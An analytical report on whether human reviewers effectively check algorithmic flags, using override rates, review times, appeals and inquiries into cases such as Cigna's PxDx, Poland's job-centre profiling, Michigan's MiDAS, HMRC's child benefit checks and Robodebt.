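According to one argument, software distances officials from the people they decide about. An official who sees a number instead of a person may find it easier to make a harsh decision and feel that the machine was responsible for it. The concern is older than AI. Eiermann and colleagues quote the sociologist Max Weber on administration by "calculable rules", applied "without regard for persons". Weber contrasted this with decisions based on an official's sympathy or favour, so some distance can also protect people from favouritism.

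The child protection evidence mostly counts against a strong version of this argument. Conflicting scores led the Douglas County teams to talk more about the details of a family's situation. One of Snow's participants thought that long experience, not software, made social workers too tolerant of neglect, and that tools helped them reflect. Another said the tool reminded her to ask whether she was dismissing a family just because she had seen it so often.

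A score may still make officials more comfortable with a decision they have already reached. The Douglas County teams considered their work done when the score agreed with them. One of Snow's participants preferred the tool's data to telephone advice from other professionals, because those professionals could later say, "I never said that", while the tool gave her a record to point to if someone questioned her decision. Another participant feared that staff would eventually accept whatever the tool produced and stop speaking to people.

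None of this directly measures how much responsibility officials feel. Hotline staff deal with families through calls and files, and other colleagues investigate, so this division of work could create distance even without software. A fairer test would compare how the Douglas County teams talked about families with and without the score. Scores can also change decisions without reducing concern for the outcome. In Green and Chen's pretrial experiment, people reacted more strongly to risk after seeing a score, which suggests that they worried more about one outcome rather than becoming indifferent.

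### Do reviewers take the blame for the system?

Another argument is that reviewers bear too much responsibility. Madeleine Clare Elish, whose work Snow cites, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person closest to it can take the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the system's reputation.

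In one story from Snow's interviews, a practitioner visited a school to discuss a child whom the tool had flagged as high risk, and staff told her that the child had died. She found this very embarrassing. She had to face the school even though she had no power to correct the tool's data, which was often out of date.

Practitioners had more control over their decisions than over the tools. The Douglas County teams nearly always kept their original decision, and Allegheny supervisors could override even a mandatory flag. One Allegheny call screener complained of having "very limited power", but Cheng and colleagues attributed the complaint to supervisors having the final say, not to the software. The evidence therefore supports only part of Elish's argument, at least for staff who have several minutes per case and colleagues to consult.

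Workers sometimes expected trouble for disagreeing with a score. One Douglas County team decided to close a report but worried that a supervisor would overturn the decision "because of the score". In Allegheny County, supervisors who overrode a mandatory flag had to document their reasons, so if the child later came to harm, the file would show the flag and who had overridden it.

Suppose a worker expects ten times as much blame for missing a child in danger as for an unnecessary investigation. Under the threshold rule, to protect herself she should investigate whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 9%. If a high score on file doubles the blame for a miss, her threshold falls to about 5%. She would then investigate some families she otherwise would not have, even if she thought the score was wrong and her estimate of the danger had not changed.

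The two arguments predict different patterns of deference. If software mainly made officials feel less responsible, they should follow low scores as readily as high ones. If officials mainly feared blame for missing a case, they should defer to high scores and resist low ones. Both changed decisions in Douglas County moved towards an investigation after a high score, as did the answer from the one participant in Snow's study who deferred. This fits fear of blame better, but there are only three cases, and a worker who was afraid for the child would make the same choice.

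## Override rates, review times and appeals in official records

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people. Early statistics suggest that clerks rejected its result in just under 1 case in 100, and accounts of this figure mention fear of a supervisor's reaction. Such figures cover far more decisions than interviews or transcripts can, but agencies seldom publish the information needed to tell whether reviewers were right to agree with the system.

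### Poland's override rate

The Polish system put each person into one of three groups, called profiles, which determined what help the person could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by Jędrzej Niklas, explains that the system used 24 pieces of information. Eight, including age, gender and disability, came from registration, and the rest came from an interview that a clerk conducted at a computer. One group, with between 2% and 5% of people, was for those considered likely to find work quickly. About two-thirds went into a middle group that could apply for the widest range of help. Around 30% went into a group for people with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centres had little to offer them in practice.

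Clerks could accept or refuse the profile the computer produced, and they accepted 99 in 100. Yet in a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change. The evaluation's figures are shares of job centres and the override rate is a share of decisions, so they can't be compared directly. Still, it is hard to believe that clerks with such a low opinion of profiling thought 99 in 100 profiles were right.

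Niklas's other two reasons are that most clerks lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and that they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, also looks beyond individual psychology and finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped how staff supervised the algorithm. The remedy depends on the cause, since a warning about automation bias won't help a clerk who has no time to think about the case.

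The override rate may also miss some disagreements, because clerks helped choose the answers behind the score. If someone explained at length why they could not return to work, the clerk had to match the explanation to one of 22 options. A clerk who knew roughly how the scoring worked could pick the option most likely to produce the profile she thought was right, and the system would then record her as agreeing with that profile. Niklas reports that staff sometimes adjusted decisions to meet the unemployed person's expectations, though he does not say at what stage.

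The scoring rules were initially secret, and *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that presenting profiling as technical and scientific helped to justify the secrecy. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, obtained the rules after a court case and published them. Some unemployed people then used them to influence their own results.

### What an override rate can show

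Suppose software flags 10,000 claims and 95% of the flags are correct. A reviewer who made no mistakes would override 500 flags, or 5%. The table compares this reviewer with three others.

| Reviewer | Flags overridden | Wrong flags overridden | Correct flags overridden | Wrong decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Is right in half of her overrides | 500 | 250 | 250 | 500 |
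| Overrides at random | 500 | 25 | 475 | 950 |
| Confirms everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

Three of the four reviewers override 5% of flags, but one of them makes no mistakes and another makes 950. The reviewer whose overrides are right half the time makes as many mistakes as the one who confirms every flag, but half of her mistakes clear a guilty claimant instead of punishing an innocent one.

A low override rate does not prove automation bias. In his study of six American welfare systems, Dedyaev uses the frequency of overrides to judge whether human oversight is merely nominal. If the software is very accurate, even a reviewer who makes no mistakes will rarely override it, so this test could wrongly classify their oversight as nominal.

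The override rate is more useful alongside an independent estimate of the share of flags that are wrong, because dividing the first by the second gives the largest share of wrong flags that reviewers could have corrected. If reviewers override 1% of all flags and 5% of all flags are wrong, they have corrected at most a fifth of the wrong ones.

For Poland, this means clerks could have corrected at least half of the errors only if at least 98% of the profiles were right. If the Polish system had been 68% accurate, like the Swedish employment service's algorithm, clerks could have corrected at most about 3% of its errors. The two systems had different tasks, so this comparison is only an illustration. But Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory, which makes 98% accuracy hard to believe.

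The Polish figure is fairly good evidence that clerks corrected few mistakes, but weak evidence about why. It is also a little uncertain what counted as a mistake, because a profile was partly a decision about who deserved help, and no later event could show which profile a person should have had.

A high override rate is just as ambiguous when most flags are wrong, as in the earlier fraud example. Money-laundering alerts at banks have a reputation for being wrong even more often, with staff dismissing most of them.

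A dismissal rate alone does not show whether an analyst dismissed the right alerts. If a bank team receives 1,000 alerts and 50 deserve a report to the authorities, a perfect analyst dismisses 95% of the alerts. An analyst who dismisses every alert unread has a similar rate, 100%, but misses all 50. An analyst who dismisses a random 95% has the same rate as the perfect analyst, but only two or three of the 50 alerts she reports deserve it.

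Complaints are also unlikely to reveal these errors. A money launderer whose alert was dismissed has no reason to object, and in many countries a bank is not allowed to tell a customer that it has reported a suspicion.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Review times can show that reviewers are not reading the files, for example when they spend only a second on each one. An override rate alone cannot show this. A well-known example comes from American health insurance, where many states require an insurer's doctors to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, used a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), which compares a test or treatment with a list of the conditions for which Cigna considers it acceptable. If the patient's diagnosis is not on the list, the system flags the claim and a Cigna doctor signs the denial. PxDx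 is more than a decade old and works by simple matching, so it is much cruder than a modern risk model.

ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022. According to company documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and that a batch of 50 took 10 seconds.

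One Cigna medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had worked eight hours every weekday and done nothing else, she would have had about ten seconds per claim, an estimate that does not depend on the 1.2-second average. By comparison, Snapchat's moderators took about 18 seconds to judge a short post. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard that showed how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

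Cigna disputes this account and told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say doctors rejected claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing setting out both sides' positions, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and could work efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical evidence.

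That defence is somewhat persuasive if the doctor only has to confirm that a code is missing from a list. But Cigna's letters told patients that their care was not "medically necessary", which is a different question. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay for the test. A reviewer could not have found the mistake by reading the codes more slowly, because the evidence was in his medical record.

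Nobody can calculate an override rate from these figures, because the former doctors said the totals covered only denials. If the doctors had also reviewed and approved 100,000 flagged claims, they would have overridden 25% of the flags, compared with 0% if they had approved none. The rate seems to have been closer to zero. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, gave no count but told ProPublica that PxDx claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that."

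The company's finances help explain the speed. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Officials estimated that this would add more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Former executives said an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor examine the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Careful review would therefore have cost more than it saved. Until then, Cigna had paid every claim for the test without looking at the file. Without the quick denials, it would probably have kept paying most of these claims rather than reviewing them more thoroughly.

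### Where the litigation stands

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. They accused the company of wrongfully delegating its duty to evaluate claims to PxDx, and of misleading customers into believing it would assess their claims individually (Axios, *AI lawsuits spread to health*, 2023).

In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to continue. He dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he let the plaintiffs amend those claims. They chose not to. The surviving claims accuse Cigna of breaching its duties to plan members under federal law and of breaking California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes their survival to Cigna's own requirement that a human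 doctor evaluate the need for care. The dispute is now mainly about whether patients received the review they were promised, and they might win that argument without showing that any particular denial was medically wrong.

One plaintiff dropped out on 12 August 2026, leaving two, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Twelve days later, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked the court for slightly later deadlines. By then, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its last corporate witness was due to testify between 13 and 15 October. Under the proposed timetable, the plaintiffs would ask on 29 October 2026 to represent a wider class of patients, and the final brief on that question would follow in March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action in Connecticut involves many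 of the same documents and witnesses.

As of that August filing, the 1.2-second average was still disputed and had not been established in court. The documents might show whether it is accurate and how many flagged claims the doctors chose not to deny.

### Why reversal rates mislead

Few people appeal, which limits the use of appeals as a test of the original decisions. The test otherwise seems simpler, since a reversed decision was presumably wrong. In one internal document, Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. The California plaintiffs put the figure at roughly 0.2% of policyholders, in a complaint quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. Neither figure is a measured appeal rate, since Cigna's is a forecast and the plaintiffs' is an allegation.

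If 5% of the 300,000 denials led to an appeal and 80% of the 15,000 appeals succeeded (the 80% is invented), Cigna would have reversed 12,000 denials. A critic could report that four out of five challenged denials were wrong, and the company could reply that 96% of its denials stood. Neither figure shows much about the 285,000 denials that were not appealed. The overall error rate would be 4% if all of those were correct and 99% if all were wrong. With an appeal rate of 0.2%, there would be only 600 appeals, and the range would be wider.

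People who appeal are also unlikely to be typical. They may have stronger cases, in which case their reversal rate would be too high an estimate for everyone. Or they may have more time, money or medical knowledge, while others with equally good cases pay the bill. Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that the company knew many patients would rather pay than appeal. Cigna's list concentrated on tests and treatments costing a few hundred dollars, which a patient may decide is too little to appeal over.

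Van Terheyden's case shows that the outcome of an appeal can depend on who hears it. When he appealed to Cigna, another of its doctors upheld the denial because Van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although his own doctor had discovered the deficiency through the test. He then appealed to an independent reviewer, who found the test medically necessary about seven months after it took place, and Cigna eventually paid. In statistics on internal appeals alone, the original denial would have counted as correct.

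A successful appeal does not always mean that the first reviewer did a poor job. Cigna says its doctors overturn denials when they receive information establishing medical necessity. If a patient sends a record that the first doctor could not have seen, the denial was wrong, but the doctor may have judged the available evidence properly. In that case, the fault lies with a process that denied the claim before asking for the record.

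A reversal rate would have been even less informative in Poland. Niklas writes that unemployed people there had no right to challenge the computer's result or demand human intervention, though many complained through general administrative law. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal criticised the lack of a legal framework for asking to change a profile. The only rule it found let a job centre set a new profile if the person's situation changed while they were following their action plan, which did not help someone whose profile had been wrong from the start.

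Online platforms handle far more decisions, and complaining usually takes only a few clicks. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires them to publish the number of complaints about moderation decisions, the number of decisions they reversed and indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. The reversal rate depends heavily on the denominator. If software removes a million posts, users complain about 20,000 and the platform restores 6,000, it has reversed 30% of the challenged decisions but only 0.6% of all removals. Neither percentage is the error rate, because many users never notice a removal or don't care enough to object, while some spammers may contest everything, which lowers the first percentage.

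Schroeder and colleagues' experiment suggests that an error rate a platform calculates itself may be too low if the moderators who judged the removals had seen the software's flags. Counts of "human" decisions have a similar weakness, because a moderator may have spent two seconds confirming a flag. These counts would be more informative if platforms separated posts software flagged from posts users reported.

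### Splitting overrides by whether the flag was right

An agency could learn far more from its existing flags by thoroughly checking a random sample that includes both confirmed and overridden ones. The checkers should not know what the software or the original reviewer concluded, and they would need fresh evidence, such as an interview or an employer's payslip.

Suppose reviewers have confirmed 9,500 flags and overridden 500. The agency checks 300 of the confirmed flags and finds that 12 were wrong, or 4%. It also checks 200 of the overridden flags and finds that 120 were wrong, or 60%. Applying these shares to all 10,000 flags gives the following estimates:

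| | Flag was wrong | Flag was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer confirmed it | 380 | 9,120 |
| Reviewer overrode it | 300 | 200 |

On these estimates, the reviewers caught 300 of 680 wrong flags, or 44%, and mistakenly dismissed about 2% of the correct ones. Neither figure can be worked out from the 5% override rate alone. The estimates are uncertain because the agency checked only 300 confirmed flags and found 12 wrong. The total number of wrongly confirmed flags could plausibly be anywhere from about 220 to 650, so the reviewers could have caught as few as a third of the wrong flags or as many as three-fifths. The agency would need to check more of the confirmed flags before judging its staff.

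To learn how many of the 380 wrong confirmations the software caused, the agency would still need to compare these reviewers with others who saw no flag. Recording when each reviewer opened the file and which documents they looked at would help distinguish reviewers who misread the evidence from those who never saw it.

Outsiders can check such figures only if the agency shares the data. New York's labour department, which runs the state's unemployment insurance, has claimed more than $36 billion in "prevented fraud". According to Dedyaev, the department could not document this figure for the State Comptroller's auditors and refused to give them the data they needed to check it. If the total includes honest people's claims that the department blocked by mistake, those errors make the system look more successful.

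## Inquiries into reviews that failed

After a serious failure, a court, an auditor or a public inquiry can often make an agency hand over its records, though New York's auditors did not get the data they asked for. Such records can show what the software flagged, what the reviewer saw and what happened to the person affected. In several well-known cases, the reviewer had little chance of correcting a wrong flag, and in some there was no reviewer.

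### How Michigan's software found fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. The agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly the whole fraud investigation unit, according to Gilman. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* (2020) describes MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system followed fixed rules, which the agency called logic trees.

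When an employer's records did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply if they dealt with the agency online and 14 if they used the post. Under the rules, failing to reply counted as fraud, as did certain multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant also said she had not meant to give false information. If she did not appeal within 30 days, the agency demanded the money back plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could then take her tax refunds and part of her wages.

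Many of the mismatches came from averaging. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaged over 13 weeks, her wages come to $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden earnings in every week she claimed. One notice listed Khadija Cole as having earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks, the kind of identical weekly figures that averaging produces. The agency demanded $4,706 from her, plus a penalty of $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in a bankruptcy settlement, so hers is not a clear case of false accusation.

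### What Michigan's staff could check

Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) reports that the agency later admitted that most cases between 2013 and 2015 had no human review at any stage. In other cases, staff opened the file or made the finding themselves, but they used the same logic trees. An examiner who saw an unanswered questionnaire had to make a finding of fraud, even if she disagreed with the flag.

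In Michelle Davison's case, a reviewer with more freedom could have noticed that the agency had a returned letter and a new address for her before it found her guilty of fraud. Employees' names appear beside all but one of the steps in her file. The agency posted her a questionnaire in October 2014, but she testified that she never received it and had probably moved by then. A notice sent to the same address two weeks later came back as undeliverable. In December, Davison phoned the agency with a new address. The agency sent its fraud finding there in January but never sent the questionnaire again. She says she learned of the accusation only when the tax authorities intercepted her refund. She won a late appeal in May 2017.

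It is not always clear whether a person made the decision. The system marked automatic steps "batch". In another claimant's case, the agency's witness said an examiner had made the fraud findings, but the decisive steps were marked "batch" and took place within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

Before MiDAS, Michigan's staff apparently considered how a fraud finding would affect the claimant. CSG, a consulting company that helped plan the system, reported that staff were reluctant to find fraud because they saw it as "too punitive on the claimant", and it advised the agency to reverse this culture. CSG also recommended that examiners review the software's proposed decisions and send any disagreement to a manager for approval, which would have made overriding the software more trouble than agreeing with it. The agency went further and let the software decide. CSG's account is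 second-hand, and the company disapproved of the reluctance, but it suggests that concern for claimants affected the staff's decisions.

Some people inside the agency objected to the new rules. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the policy unit, says in the same court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* that he recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The agency's director switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015 after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. Employees who dealt with the accused had less influence. The head of the unit that collected overpayments had no power to stop a collection, and when claimants called to ask about the finding, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service. Gilman reports that the agency left more than 90% of calls to its help line unanswered.

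### Whether review lowered Michigan's error rate

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency later rechecked its fraud findings. In the first batch, it reversed 20,965 of 22,427, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The widely reported figure of more than 20,000 false accusations comes from this batch, but the final total was about twice as high. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate figures for cases with and without an investigator.

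| Who made the original finding | Findings rechecked | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these total about 44,000 reversals. Gilman writes that MiDAS made its accusations without human involvement, but by the agency's count, investigators handled more than a third of them.

The agency did not send cases to investigators at random and has not explained how it chose them, so the recheck does not show that investigators halved the error rate. The recheck also covered only people who had received a fraud penalty, so it left out every flag that an investigator dismissed.

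These gaps matter because the published figures fit excellent review and no effective review equally well. Of the 22,589 findings that involved an investigator, about 12,650 stood and 9,940 did not. If 85% of the flags that reached investigators were wrong, as in the computer-only cases, and investigators confirmed every correct one, they must have received about 84,000 flags and dismissed 86% of the wrong ones. If only 44% of the flags were wrong, investigators could have confirmed every flag and produced the same result.

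What they do show is that findings with an investigator were still wrong far too often. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on cases with "some level of staff involvement", gives reasons for 6,872 reversals:

- In 72%, the agency had averaged quarterly wages, a practice that the U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed.
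- In 15%, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new.
- In 7.5%, relevant information had arrived after the decision.
- In 5%, nobody had overpaid the claimant, so there could be no fraud.

A careful reviewer could have caught the last group from the file, and some of the second group by making a phone call. In the largest group, a reviewer who checks the arithmetic will find it correct if the agency accepts averaged wages as proof. To catch this group, she would have had to reject the agency's method or ask the employer for weekly figures, which the agency says employers were often slow to provide.

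According to the agency's final report, most reversals involved people who had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They had made a mistake, but the accusation and the penalty were wrong. A reversal therefore did not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The software could not judge intent, and a reviewer bound by the same rules was not asked to judge it.

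Returning the decisions to staff did not necessarily solve this. David Blanchard, a lawyer for the claimants, told Metro Times that the agency was still following many of the same "abusive standards" through staff instead of a computer. He had an interest in saying so, but the logic trees make the complaint plausible. The courts have not fully settled whether the process was lawful. According to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a federal appeals court granted two supervisors immunity in 2023 because no clearly established law prohibited what they had done to the four remaining plaintiffs. Those plaintiffs had received notices and a right of appeal before losing any money, and the court did not decide whether the forms violated the Constitution. A separate case against the agency ended in a $20 million settlement. By Dedyaev's account, that was nine years after the automatic findings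 stopped.

### The check that Britain's tax authority dropped

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents generally have to live in the United Kingdom, so HMRC matched its records with Home Office data on air travel to find claimants who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks. The data were known to include people who booked a flight but never boarded, and to miss people who came home by ferry or train. The BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments* describes families who flew out of Belfast, returned to Dublin and drove home across a border with no routine passport checks.

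HMRC knew that the data could not prove where anyone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first looked in the payroll tax system (PAYE) for signs that a flagged claimant was still working in Britain. That check removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it dropped the check from the start of the process. In a written answer, it told Parliament that this was to "streamline the process" (UK Parliament, 2025). The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) adds that the experienced staff HMRC had planned to use were not available, and that HMRC thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them.

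A human still made each decision. HMRC told the auditors that staff suspended payments manually, following guidance. The staff mainly saw a travel record, while the evidence that could have contradicted it was in another HMRC system. They opened 23,794 enquiries and stopped the payments immediately. Parents then had to prove that they lived in Britain. For flagged trips to most European countries, they received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. One parent whose benefit had stopped worked at Tesco, a British supermarket, and pointed out in The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* that nobody could do that job from Austria. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that another family had missed a flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate.

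By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed 59% of the claimants as eligible and 38% as ineligible. The missing check explains only part of the wrongful suspensions. When HMRC brought back a simpler version of the check in the autumn, it automatically restored 5,327 payments, about 38% of the roughly 14,000 it had wrongly suspended. The other parents had to prove their eligibility in some other way, such as by telephone. Payroll records do not cover the self-employed, and the Home Office search had also grown from one year of travel to five, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only later.

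The pilot should also have been a warning. HMRC classed 61% of its pilot enquiries as ineligible. It regarded this as a success, because the rate in its other child benefit checks was about 50%, and as a reason to suspend payments immediately. But the figure also means that nearly four in ten of the families whose money stopped may have done nothing wrong. The share could be higher, because HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, and some of them may have missed the letter.

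Under the threshold rule, a 61% chance of ineligibility justifies a suspension only if wrongly suspending a family is less than about 1.6 times as bad as continuing to pay someone who has left. At 38%, suspension is justified only if wrongly suspending a family is the less harmful mistake. Waiting a month for an answer would have cost HMRC about £108 for a claimant with one child, at 2026–27 rates, which is modest compared with a sudden loss of income for a family that depends on it.

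The managers who removed the check did not weigh these harms properly. They made the decision at a working-level workshop in May 2025, without a formal risk assessment, and HMRC's internal auditors later found that no senior official was responsible for the scheme. The scheme's performance measures covered ineligible claims and money saved, but included no direct target for how claimants fared. HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October, after a surge in calls, and apologised. By April 2026, it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

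### Unexplained scores in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials reviewed the applications that the software selected. From 2013, the tax authorities used a model to score applications for the risk of fraud or error. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that an official had to examine each high-scoring application by hand but received no information about why the score was high.

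A reviewer who receives a score without reasons knows to be suspicious but has nothing to check. If she had known why the model flagged a case, she could have asked the parent for a missing childcare invoice or ignored a flag based on nationality. Gilman writes that parents also could not find out why officials suspected them or which documents were missing, although they had to prove their innocence. As many as 30,000 parents faced accusations, often with demands for thousands of euros, and the authorities took more than 1,600 children of affected families into foster care.

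A parliamentary investigation criticised an "attitude of mistrust" that followed from an assumption that 80% of recipients were fraudsters. Suppose an official finds evidence in the file that is four times as likely for an honest parent as for a dishonest one. If she starts by believing that 20% of the parents she reviews are dishonest, this evidence lowers the probability that this parent is dishonest to about 6%, but if she starts at 80%, it lowers it only to 50%. A starting belief of 80% also meets the 80% threshold used earlier, so she could justify a sanction before opening the file.

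The model was only one part of the scandal. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, and demanded full repayment over small mistakes. Better explanations of the scores would not have prevented either problem, so the harm to parents is a poor measure of how much damage the unexplained scores did.

### Robodebt and the removal of human checks

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, repeated Michigan's averaging error on a larger scale. It compared the income benefit recipients reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Staff had previously treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and could ask an employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the mismatch themselves. If they did not, the system could spread their annual income evenly across the year and calculate a debt from the result.

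Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". No official assessed the evidence for most of these debts, so Robodebt is good evidence of what can happen when an agency removes human checks. It provides almost no evidence of how reviewers respond to a flag, although it is sometimes given as an example of officials trusting a computer too much.

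### A father's photograph and a closed ChatGPT account

In 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the photographs to his Google account, where software flagged them as child sexual abuse material. Google closed the account and reported him. The police investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime. Google refused to restore the account, and he lost years of emails and photographs. *The New York Times* made the case public in August 2022.

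Google employs people to review such flags, and it told the newspaper that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures. A reviewer who saw only the images could not know that a nurse had requested them. This missing context explains the first decision better than the failed appeal, in which the father described the medical problem. The nurse's request could have supported him, but Google stood by its decision and pointed to another video in his account that it considered problematic. Google has not published enough about the appeal to show why the new information did not change its decision.

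The opposite error became public in February 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI said that in June 2025 its systems had flagged the ChatGPT account of the person who later carried out the attack. Staff reviewed the account, and the company closed it but did not alert the police. According to OpenAI, the activity had not met its threshold for a referral, which was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

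These reviewers had read the flagged material and could act on it. They seem to have taken the flag seriously, since the company closed the account, so their decision depended mainly on how much risk justified calling the police. Suppose one in 1,000 people who write similar messages later attacks someone. Referring all 1,000 would send the police to 999 people who would not have attacked anyone. If a missed attack is 10,000 times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold rule still favours referring them, because it requires a probability of only about 0.01%. Cases with such low odds will almost never meet a rule that requires an imminent threat. Whether OpenAI's staff misapplied their rule or correctly applied a bad one depends on what the messages contained and how they compared with those in other flagged accounts.

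### Why the reviewers did not correct the error

| Case | What the reviewer had | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, computer alone | No reviewer | Review did not exist |
| Michigan, with staff | The file and the agency's logic trees | The rules dictated the answer |
| HMRC | A travel record and guidance | The payroll check had gone, and staff lacked the experience to do it |
| Netherlands | A high score without reasons | Missing information and a presumption of fraud |
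| Robodebt | Usually no reviewer | Review did not exist |
| Google | Photographs without the medical context | Missing information, then a failed appeal |
| OpenAI | The flagged account | A high threshold for calling the police |

Automation bias is hard to find in these cases because most of the reviewers lacked either evidence against the flag or the freedom to overrule it. Some of Michigan's investigators may have shown it, for example when they confirmed fraud although the claimant had received no overpayment. But in most cases, an examiner using the logic tree on paper instead of MiDAS would have reached the same result, so training examiners to distrust computers would not have changed it.

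These records also show less evidence that reviewers lacked time than one might expect, and none reports a review time like Cigna's disputed 1.2 seconds. Michigan's layoffs and HMRC's staff shortage suggest that pressure on staff mattered, but mainly because managers responded to it by removing a check. The formal findings mostly blame those managers and their rules, so officially, at least, the reviewers did not become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

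### What disasters leave out

Inquiries are a biased sample because they follow disasters. Two hypothetical countries each have 1,000 systems in which people review flags. In one, review fails badly in 20 systems, and all 20 lead to an inquiry. In the other, it fails in 400, but only the 20 worst attract enough attention to prompt one. Someone who read every inquiry report from both countries would see 20 failures in each and could not tell which country had the better reviewers.

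The same problem affects explanations of why reviews fail. Inexperienced staff and unexplained scores may be just as common in systems that work well, which inquiries don't usually examine, so finding them repeatedly in failed systems doesn't show that they cause failure. A researcher would need to study both kinds of system to find out whether they do.

Michigan and HMRC are more informative than the other cases because they rechecked nearly all the affected decisions from a particular period, not only those of people who complained. About 70% of fraud findings in Michigan were reversed, and 59% of suspended claimants in Britain were eligible. These are reasonable estimates for those two schemes but little guide to any other. Counting the people whom the payroll check removed, the National Audit Office found that 54% of matches in HMRC's pilot were ineligible, compared with 38% in the expanded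 scheme. But HMRC had also begun to accept a phone call as proof of eligibility, which probably raised the number of people it cleared, so the auditors warn against a simple comparison.

Some failures are also much more likely than others to lead to an inquiry. If thousands of families lose their income in the same month, they will contact journalists and members of parliament. A reviewer who wrongly dismisses one correct fraud flag a week for ten years will probably never appear in a report. A missed warning like the one in Canada becomes public only if someone later gets hurt.

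## Legal duties and design changes meant to make review effective

HMRC's temporary staff and Michigan's examiners were humans in the loop, but they had little chance of correcting a wrong flag. Lawmakers in the European Union and Britain have tried to prevent this by setting conditions for human involvement. Some agencies and researchers have instead changed how reviewers work, for example by hiding the score or asking for a judgement before showing the flag.

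### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, as stopping a benefit does. The article has exceptions, such as when a national law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. European data protection authorities advise that a decision is still solely automated unless a human reviewer considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the result.

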